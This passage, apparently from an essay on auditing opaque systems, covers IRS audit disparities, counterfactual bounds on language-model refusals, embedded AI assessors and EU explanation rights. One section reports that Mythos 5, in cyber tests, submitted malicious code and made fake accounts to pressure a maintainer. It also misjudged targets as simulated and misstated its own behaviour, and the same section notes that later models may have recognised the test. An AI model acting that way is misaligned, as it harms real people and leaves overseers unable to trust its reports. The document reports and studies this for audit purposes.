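These bounds describe what the IRS did in 2014. To find out why the gap arose, Elzayn and colleagues asked whom the IRS would have audited if it had been looking for something else. Ordinary audit records aren't enough to answer this, since they show underpaid tax only for the returns the IRS chose to audit. The random audits solve this problem because every kind of return had some chance of selection, which provides overlap, and the researchers know what an audit of each sampled return would find.

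The researchers treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as the whole population, ranked them in four ways, and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of EITC returns that the IRS actually audited. Two rankings used total underpaid tax from any source, and two used the amount of refundable credits overclaimed. In each pair, one ranking used the true amounts, which no tax authority could know in advance, and the other used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

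| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Underpayment found per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion |

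Changing the objective reverses the direction of the gap, and the linear estimates reverse in the same way. The estimates may not bound these simulated gaps, though, because the North Carolina check used real audits and the covariances could differ under each new rule.

The reversal occurs because the two objectives favor different kinds of error. Someone who wrongly claims a child can overclaim no more than the maximum credit, which for the EITC was $6,143 in 2014. Someone who hides business income can underpay by far more, and may hide so much that they appear poor enough for the EITC. By the probabilistic estimate, 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. But the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. An error about a dependent appeared in 80% of the returns with the largest true credit overclaims,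 while 86% of those with the largest total underpayment had underreported business income.

The researchers estimate that auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs an average of $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns by predicted total underpayment instead of predicted overclaims would raise the yearly cost from $13 million to $134 million, while the amount found would rise by $1.8 billion. The IRS might not have enough trained staff to make this change quickly. When the researchers kept the share of audits going to business returns at its actual level, the total-underpayment rules selected more Black taxpayers than they did without that constraint, but still fewer than the IRS did.

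### How far the simulations describe the IRS's own model

The researchers designed all four simulated rules themselves. They couldn't publish the details of the IRS's system, which combines several programmes, fixed rules and risk scores, and they didn't rerun it with a different objective. The audit rates in the table are therefore those the simulated rules would produce, and drawing conclusions about the IRS from them requires further argument.

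The researchers offer three pieces of evidence. Government documents say that the Dependent Database is designed to find people who claim credits they aren't eligible for. The rule based on predicted overclaims produces a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96. And the IRS audited returns for which the researchers' model predicted large overclaims much more often than those for which it predicted large total underpayment.

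This is good evidence that the focus on credits contributed to the gap, but weaker evidence about how the rest arose, since two models can produce similar gaps for different reasons, just as different imitations of COMPAS fit its scores equally well. Even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed, a focus on credits would produce a gap of only 1.08 points. Prediction errors may explain much of the remainder. The researchers used the random audits to test one part of the IRS's real system, its measure of whether a taxpayer has wrongly claimed a child. The measure's errors also tended towards more audits of Black taxpayers, possibly because the system uses birth records, which lack the father's details for 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others.

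In another experiment, the researchers removed six inputs from their model of credit overclaims, all of them unevenly distributed by race. The gap fell substantially, while the model detected about as much overclaiming as before. They warn that the IRS might not get the same result by dropping the same inputs.

The simulations also assume that taxpayers would keep filing the same returns. If the IRS focused on business income, people might hide less of it, or hide it differently. Random audits from before the change can't reveal that response.

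### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's "initial findings support the conclusion" that Black taxpayers may make up a larger share of audits than of the population, according to L.A. Focus. He said the agency was considering focusing on broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims.

The IRS then cut the number of EITC audits and introduced a new scoring model in 2024. A review of these changes by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), reports that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 a year earlier. The cut spares many Black taxpayers an audit, but it doesn't necessarily make selection more even. If the IRS halved its audits at random, the gap in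 percentage points would also halve, but Black taxpayers would still face 2.9 to 4.7 times as many audits per return as other taxpayers.

Two pilot studies address selection more directly. One tests machine learning against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible credit claims of all kinds. The other, which began in August 2024, selects EITC returns with doubtful business expenses to test the finding that focusing on larger underpayments would raise more money and reduce the disparity. The IRS expected preliminary results from it in June 2025. The agency has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, but more is still missing for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

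Outsiders have had trouble judging whether the IRS's changes worked. A Treasury Department subcommittee, in its *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), called them promising but said it had been unable to assess them thoroughly. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, but it doesn't appear to have published a new estimate of the gap. Deep staff cuts have also reduced its capacity to audit. *Wealthy Tax Cheats Reaping the Benefits* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a TIGTA finding that audit revenue fell by 35% in the fiscal year after 2024, following those cuts.

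The IRS plans to use the same kind of race probabilities to estimate the racial makeup of the people it audits. If it adds up the probabilities, it will get the probabilistic estimate, which was the low end of the range in 2014. Comparing that figure with the earlier linear estimate would exaggerate any improvement. The IRS would also have to check the two covariances again, because a new way of selecting returns could change their signs, and the true gap might no longer lie between the two estimates.

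## Language models that are retired or unreleased

The IRS let a few researchers study how it selects returns but restricted what they could publish. AI companies have begun offering similar terms for language models that outsiders cannot query. Some of these models are retired. Once a company retires a model, outsiders can run it only if the company released its weights, the numbers that training produces. Other models have never been public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, so outsiders who test only the final version may miss them.

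Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 then became widely available again, but according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for US-based organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic had unveiled the models days before the ban, so an auditor would have had few saved outputs.

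### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Assessors can see this material and publish their conclusions. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says they have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

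METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to say so under its agreement with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). They may also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.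 OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce, which also has access, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

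An assessor's published figure could narrow an outside auditor's range, as the lender's approval figure did in the loan example. But under Transluce's terms, the public will not get such figures for an internal-only model.

### The same random draw

Knowing a model's exact refusal rates may not settle what it would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose a model refuses prompt A 60% of the time and prompt B, a rewording of the same request, 30% of the time. After the model refuses prompt A, the user asks whether it would also have refused prompt B, given the same random numbers.

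If 60 of 100 equally likely draws lead to refusal under prompt A and 30 lead to refusal under prompt B, the 30 could all be among the 60, in which case half of the refusals under A would also have occurred under B. The 30 could also all be among the 40 draws that led to an answer under A, in which case none would. Given that the model refused prompt A, the chance that it would have refused prompt B is therefore between 0 and 50%.

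Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive exact bounds for systems that move from one state to another with known probabilities. Text generation fits this description if the state is the text so far. Let p be the probability of the observed output under the actual prompt, and q the probability of the output in question under the other prompt. Without further assumptions:

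Lower bound = the larger of 0 and (p + q − 1)/p

Upper bound = the smaller of 1 and q/p

Zhang and colleagues' method gives the same bounds, but these formulas need only two probabilities.

The range widens if the auditor knows only that the refusal rate under B is between 20% and 50%. The lower bound is still 0, because at a rate of 20%, every refusal under B could fall among the draws that led to an answer under A. The upper bound rises to 50/60, or about 83%.

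### How the sampler affects the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the neural network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one at random. Two samplers can follow the same probabilities and still lead to different answers about what would have happened with the same random draw. In this simplified example, a single choice between "refuse" and "answer" decides the whole response.

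One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down a fixed list of options, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds the number. If "refuse" comes first, the model refuses prompt A when the number is below 0.6 and prompt B when it is below 0.3. Half of the draws that led to refusal under A would also have led to refusal under B.

Another sampler first sorts the options from most to least likely, a natural step in top-p sampling, which is a common setting that leaves out the least likely tokens. Under A, "refuse" comes first, so the model still refuses when the number is below 0.6. Under B, "answer" comes first, so the model refuses only when the number is 0.7 or higher. No number leads to refusal under both prompts, so the chance is 0. An auditor who saw only the refusal rates couldn't tell these samplers apart, even though they give opposite ends of the range.

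### Gumbel-max sampling and counterfactual stability

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed filling this gap with a sampler called Gumbel-max. The sampler adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each option is picked with exactly its original probability.

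Suppose the noise is 0.8 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "answer". Under A, the totals are 0.29 and −0.82, so the model refuses. Under B, the same noise gives −0.40 and −0.26, so it answers. The model refuses under B only if the noise for "refuse" is at least 0.85 higher than the noise for "answer", but under A it refuses even if the noise for "refuse" is up to 0.4 lower. Every draw that leads to refusal under B therefore also leads to refusal under A, so if the model refuses under A, the chance that it would also refuse under B is exactly 50%.

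Gumbel-max has counterfactual stability, which means that a new prompt can switch the model from one output to another only if it raises the probability of the second relative to the first. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model chooses token "A" when the probabilities are 60% for "A" and 40% for "B". With stability, it would still have chosen "A" if they had been 70% and 30%. Without stability, the formulas above would put the chance of "A" anywhere from 50% to 100%.

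Stability is also enough to solve the refusal example without Gumbel noise. Moving from prompt A to prompt B makes an answer more likely and a refusal less likely, so a draw that led to an answer under A must also lead to one under B. All 30 refusals under B must then come from the 60 under A, which again gives 50%. The sampler that sorts its options is not stable. Chatzi and colleagues warn that even Gumbel-max may lose stability when combined with top-p or top-k sampling, the latter of which keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

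With more than two options, the answer depends on the exact form of the noise. In an example from Lally and colleagues, the first set of circumstances leads to outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and Y occurs. The second set leads only to X or Z, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Without assumptions, the chance that Z would have occurred under the second set could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Gumbel-max gives 65%, while the sampler that goes down a fixed list in the order X, Y, Z gives 75%.

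Lally and colleagues consider 65% unreasonable. Z could have occurred in the first set of circumstances but didn't, and they see no reason for this to make Z more likely than usual in the second. They add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity (distinct from the monotonicity in the loan example) that, under the changed circumstances, an observed outcome can't become less likely than usual and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. The chance of Z is then exactly 60%.

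Across five test problems, including grid navigation and the treatment of sepsis, assuming stability narrowed the ranges by about 2% at most. Adding counterfactual monotonicity brought the total reduction to between 1% and 18%. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions don't exclude too many possible models. These results also mean that the assumptions can't replace knowledge of the sampler in problems like these.

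### Beckers's objection

Ravfogel and colleagues admit that Gumbel noise is one choice among several and defend it mainly by precedent, since researchers have long used similar models to study how people choose. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this choice follows neither from how language models run nor from their intended description. In practice, a model uses whatever sampler its developers wrote. In its intended description, it is a set of probabilities with true randomness, and no hidden noise carries over from one prompt to another. Beckers concludes that to find out what a model might have output under prompt B, one should run it on prompt B. On this view, the chance of refusal under B is 30%, whatever happened under A.

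Beckers argues that Gumbel-max adds a bias towards outputs close to the original. This bias can be useful, for example when comparing several models with fewer samples. But it hinders the search for a small change to a prompt that would have produced a very different output, which is a common way to explain a model's behaviour.

The table shows the chance that the model would have refused prompt B, given that it refused prompt A:

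| Assumption about the draw | Refusal rate under B is 30% | Refusal rate under B is 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 50% | 0% to 83% |
| Lally and colleagues' two assumptions, applied to the observed refusal | 30% to 50% | 20% to 83% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 33% to 83% |
| Sampler sorts options by probability | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| New random draw, as Beckers proposes | 30% | 20% to 50% |

Beckers's answer is the useful one for most audits. A regulator who wants to know how wording affects refusals needs the two refusal rates, not any details of the sampler. But a computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic program, so in a dispute over one refusal, there may be a fact about what the same numbers would have produced. If nobody knows which sampler the model used, the evidence supports only the range of 0 to 50%.

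### When the sampler and seed would settle the matter

Finding out what would have happened on one occasion with a different prompt would require rerunning the model with the same weights, settings, sampler and random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the seed, the value that starts the random number generator, fails when the original and altered prompts have different numbers of tokens. Their method saves the generator's state at each token, which takes as few as 16 whole numbers in one common software library. Replaying those states with the altered prompt then gives a single output.

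A company could therefore keep such records cheaply, but language models don't store them by default. If the sampler's code is available but its states weren't saved, the answer is a probability. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer which noise could have produced a given text under Gumbel-max sampling, then use that noise to generate alternative texts. This requires the probabilities the model gave to each token, so a transcript alone isn't enough.

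The phrase "the same random numbers" may also be unclear. Beckers notes that some programs take the seed from a detail such as the time of execution. A user who typed a different prompt might have sent it a second later and got a different seed. The question then has a definite answer only if everyone agrees to hold the random numbers fixed.

Real refusals are also many tokens long. The range of 0 to 50% still holds, because it depends only on the overall refusal rate for each prompt. The exact figure of 50% from Gumbel-max may not hold, because once two responses differ at one token, the model samples the next token from different distributions.

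### What saved conversations can support

An auditor of a retired model would have to estimate the refusal rates from saved conversations. If the model refused in 14 of 40 saved conversations beginning with prompt B, the estimated rate under B is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 50%. If the rate under A is known to be 60%, the same-draw range is then 0 to 83%. A much larger log with the same proportions would lower the upper end towards 58%, but the lower end would stay at 0.

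Few prompts occur 40 times in a log. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, so most questions about a particular prompt concern one that nobody sent. An average is easier to bound, as in the Yahoo test. If 600 of 1,000 requests closely match ones in the log, and the model refused 30% of those, its refusal rate for all 1,000 is between 18% and 58%.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a close match. A model may explain how to kill a Python process but refuse to explain how to kill a python, although the two requests share nearly every word. Bounds that assume a limit on how sharply outputs change with the distance between prompts are unreliable here unless that distance reflects the differences the model responds to. The auditor could test a measure on pairs of prompts in the log, but a log of ordinary requests may contain few pairs near the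 point where the model starts to refuse.

Many conversations also begin with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company running the service that the user usually doesn't see. A system prompt missing from the log is an unrecorded input and can cause confounding. Suppose a bank's chatbot and a writing tool use the same model. The bank's instructions make the model refuse 80% of these requests, however users word them, while the writing tool's instructions make it refuse 10%. If five in seven of the prompt A conversations came from the bank, but only two in seven of the prompt B conversations did, the refusal rates in the log would be 60% for prompt A and 30% for prompt B.

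Replacing A with B would then not have changed the refusal rate in either service. With the same probabilities and the same random numbers, a sampler would make the same choice, so every request refused under A would also have been refused under B. The true answer would be 100%, outside the range of 0 to 50%. An auditor who obtained the system prompts, or just the name of the service behind each conversation, could avoid this error by comparing refusal rates within each service.

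Long conversations present a further problem because a different first message from the user would probably have changed the model's reply, and so the user's next message. The log shows how the user responded to the original reply, which may reveal little about how they would have responded to another. How the log was collected also matters, because conversations people choose to post online probably overrepresent strange or alarming outputs.

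### Rerunning a scenario

Anyone who can still run a model can replace some of these assumptions with experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after a security incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says researchers had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

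Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs. This is a rate of 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. A transcript of one run would have been a poor guide to how the model behaves. Even someone who saw ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no unauthorised action if the true rate was 21%.

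Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the scenario in simulation and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model's own predictions of its behaviour would therefore have misled an auditor who relied on them.

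The researchers could also test an input change directly by altering one part of the scenario and comparing attack rates. AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, which the July transcripts alone could not have established. But the replays measure how often the model attacks with new random draws, so they don't determine what it would have done in the original run with that one fact changed. They also took place in a simulation, whereas the original runs had access to the live internet.

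### Using a successor as a stand-in

When a retired model is no longer available, an auditor may be able to query its successor, but then needs an assumption about how much the two models differ. Suppose the successor refuses prompt B 45% of the time, and the two models' refusal rates differ by at most 10 percentage points on 20 other prompts that appear often in the old log. If the same limit holds for prompt B, the retired model's rate was between 35% and 55%.

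That limit comes from common prompts, but companies often retrain models specifically to change how they handle rare, dangerous ones. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs, while the other models did so in one of 79. Using those models as stand-ins for Mythos 5 would have given an estimated rate of about 1% instead of 21%.

Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or realised they were being tested. Either way, a newer model is a poor stand-in for Mythos 5. If training improved its behaviour, its attack rate understates that of Mythos 5. If it recognised the test, its rate may not even describe its own behaviour outside tests.

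An auditor could instead assume only that a newer version attacks no more often than the one before, and treat the newer version's rate as a lower bound for the retired model. This assumption, a form of monotonicity across versions, is weaker than assuming that the two models behave alike. But it gives no upper bound, and it could be wrong, because retraining can make some behaviours worse while improving others.

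## Credit scores in Europe and the owner's duty to explain

Someone with a bad credit score in the European Union can ask the company that calculated it, which has a legal duty to explain the result. An auditor of a retired language model, by contrast, has to work from saved outputs and stand-ins. A true explanation can narrow the range of possible counterfactual answers even when no number of extra records would, but the person asking usually can't tell whether the explanation is true.

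### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It refused to say more, citing a trade secret, and in 2019 an Austrian court ruled that it had not given her enough information.

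The information also seemed to be wrong, because it showed CK with very good credit standing although the actual assessment had led to her rejection. When she tried to enforce the 2019 ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The intervals alone would answer some counterfactual queries. If everyone aged 30 to 39 received the same value, changing the age input from 31 to 38 would not change the score. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information.

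The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough alone. If the actual assessment differed from the result the company sent her, the company must explain the difference.

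In one paragraph of the judgment, which deals with counterfactuals, the Court wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK the extent to which a variation in the data it used would have led to a different result. Such a variation is an input change because it alters the data, not CK's circumstances. This is only one acceptable form of explanation, and the Court did not specify which variations a company must report. A company could truthfully report that a higher income would have helped and omit that a different address would have helped more.

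The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be complete enough for CK to check its accuracy. The Court replied that another part of the GDPR lets people check their own data, but it did not endorse the expert's list of scores. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but no clear right to the evidence needed to check it.

A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance, which Austrian law generally did. Embedded assessors at AI companies also see confidential material, but the company can require redactions. An authority that held the whole formula could calculate the effect of any input change itself and release only the result.

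### Rights under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, creates a second right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. In CK's case, that organisation would be the phone company. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may matter most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't clearly apply.

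Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the date that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives for the Act in general. A week earlier, an EU amendment had postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for credit assessment. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations it doesn't address keep their original dates. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much Article 86 covers before December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a private credit score launched in 2026 might never be covered. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

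The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers, rather than the people affected, a right to request internal data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The right covers only data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes credit agencies and banks.

### How an owner's answer changes the range

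The file of 1,000 loan applicants shows how useful different answers from the lender would be. Without the lender's help, we can say only that the model would have approved between 28% and 88% of applicants if all of them had been in the higher income band, A.

| What the lender says | Range if the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% to 88% |
| One rejected band B applicant would have been approved in band A | 28.1% to 88% |
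| A higher band never turns an approval into a rejection | 52% to 88% |
| The model would approve 600 of the 1,000 in band A | 60% |

The answer about one applicant adds one data point, while the statement about monotonicity provides as much information as 240 separate answers because it establishes what would have happened to everyone the model approved in band B.

It can do just as much damage if it is false. Suppose the lender applies a stricter cut-off in band A, and 200 of those 240 people would have lost their loans there, while 100 of the 360 rejected applicants would have gained one. The model would then have approved 280 + 40 + 100 = 420 people, or 42%, which is outside the range of 52% to 88%, but the auditor's file would look the same. A false answer about one applicant can move either end of the range by at most 0.1 percentage points. An owner can also mislead without lying. Northpointe,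 for example, published an equation for COMPAS that its staff later called informal.

An auditor can learn more from a single answer by assuming something about the model's shape. In the example with a limit on steepness, one applicant scored 50 with an income of $30,000, and an otherwise identical one scored 62 with $50,000. If the score can rise or fall by at most one point per thousand dollars, the first applicant would score between 50 and 58 with an income of $38,000. If the owner says she would have scored 55 at $40,000, her score at $38,000 can differ from that by at most two points, which narrows the range to between 53 and 57. If the auditor assumes monotonicity instead, no limit on steepness is needed, and a truthful statement that she would pass at $36,000 and above, but not below, settles the decision at every income.

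### Why one explanation proves little

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't admit it, but will give a reason that sounds acceptable. A company can do the same automatically:

1. It makes the real decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age.
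2. It builds a second model that ignores the feature but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the second model.

In one of their examples, the club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise. The explanation is relevant to the visitor and consistent with the decision, so the visitor cannot detect the trick. It might emerge only later that a 49-year-old in the same disguise got in.

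The second step is always possible because the substitute has to match only one decision, and exactly half of all conceivable yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden feature will match it. A single explanation, however detailed, therefore can't show that the feature played no role. It is useful as evidence only if the auditor has another reason to believe the company, such as a penalty for lying or an authority that can inspect the model.

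### Searching for contradictions

Several explanations can expose the trick. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs that match on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. They prove that every model relying on a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, so testing every input would find it. Testing every input is impractical for most models, so they measure how often a smaller search finds a pair.

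They trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and treated four of the 24 features as forbidden. They then gave each of 50 customers the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. The last column below shows how many random swaps an auditor would need for a 99% chance of finding at least one changed decision.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
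| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these are for a 99.9% chance. Either way, a single customer is unlikely to send so many requests, and the company could block anyone who tried. A failed search still provides a bound, because if 300 random swaps change no decisions, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all such swaps would change one.

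The search also requires the auditor to know every legitimate input, since two people who seem alike may differ in something only the company can see. It misses proxies too. If a lender uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity and the auditor counts postcodes as legitimate, the search will find no incoherent pair.

Companies can also prepare a false explanation for many people at once. Le Merrer and Trédan cite work by Aïvodji and colleagues on "fairwashing", in which a company trains a fairer-looking model to imitate its real one and presents the imitation as the explanation. The imitation is imperfect, so an auditor with records of past decisions can run it on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Records made before the audit, like the Broward scores, work best. Without them, the auditor could use prior expectations, as in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, but that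 works only if the expectations are right.

### Cryptographic proofs

Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography could remove the need to trust the company. Cryptographers have since developed zero-knowledge proofs for machine-learning models, which let a company prove how it calculated an output without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's contents while keeping them secret. With each decision, it supplies a proof that the committed model produces that output from that input. If everyone's proof refers to the same commitment, the company can't secretly use different models for different customers.

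The company could answer a counterfactual query in the same way, by running the committed model on altered data and proving that the model produced the output. An auditor could then add that answer to the records without taking the company's word for it. The proof wouldn't show that the original data about the customer were correct, or that an employee followed the model's output. It also wouldn't help with decisions made before the commitment, or with questions about a change in the person.

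### OpenSCHUFA

Le Merrer and Trédan also suggested that users pool their observations. A German project had already tried this on SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, which holds data on about 68 million people. In February 2018 two non-profits, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, launched OpenSCHUFA, which asked people to request their credit reports from SCHUFA and donate them to the project. *One week of OpenSchufa* (Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, 2018) reported more than 8,000 requests in the first week. After ten months there had been more than 30,000 requests and 3,000 donations, according to a later post by the same organization (2018).

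Journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, though the title of Spiegel's own article on its methods refers to 2,800 records. They found that some people had rather poor ratings even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as a default. In one case, two versions of the score differed by up to 10%. Scores were higher for older people, women and people who moved house less often, according to an account in the AI Incident Database that draws on an interview with one of the Spiegel journalists.

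The journalists did not recover the formula. Kreditwesen's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in a banking trade journal, said the sample was far too unrepresentative to do so. The journalists had themselves stressed that it wasn't representative. Donors were volunteers, and people with surprising scores had more reason to take part. OpenSCHUFA planned to ask donors for their age, gender, income, postcode and country of birth, but answering was voluntary. After May 2018 SCHUFA supplied less data, which made later donations unusable.

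Selection like this can create an age effect where none exists. Suppose 10% of both young and older people have poor scores. If 2% of young people with poor scores donate their reports and 1% of everyone else does, 18% of young donors will have poor scores, compared with 10% of older donors. More donations in the same pattern would only make the false difference look more certain.

The project's other findings depend less on how the donors came forward. One genuine report is enough to show that SCHUFA sometimes gives a poor rating without negative information, or that two versions of its score can rate the same person differently. Two reports that matched on every input except age would also have revealed an effect of age. But the old score used about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, so such a pair was unlikely among a few thousand reports.

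### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA describes it as completely transparent, with a scale from 100 to 999 points and twelve criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, reports that the company has published the criteria, how much each one matters and in which direction. Slides by Blasek (2025) explain that people previously learned the general method, such as logistic regression, but not which items counted or how much.

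Consumers can now calculate their SCHUFA score themselves, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026), so they can find the exact score that a changed input would give instead of a range. The published directions are also claims about monotonicity that people can check against their own reports. The effect of a change in the person is harder to work out because it may involve several criteria. Opening another bank account, for example, may change both the number of contracts on file and the number of recent enquiries. A higher score doesn't guarantee approval either, because companies set their own thresholds, as the consumer federation vzbv points out in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*.

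The new score can't confirm or refute what OpenSCHUFA found, because it uses a different formula. SCHUFA says that age, sex, origin and name are not criteria, according to the consumer finance publication Biallo (2026). Even if the old score had also left them out, older people could have scored higher because they tended to have longer credit histories. But researchers could use the new score to test OpenSCHUFA's method. They could collect donated reports again, try to reconstruct the score without looking at the published points, and compare their reconstruction with those points. If the donated reports produced a false age effect this time, the 2018 finding would be harder to believe.

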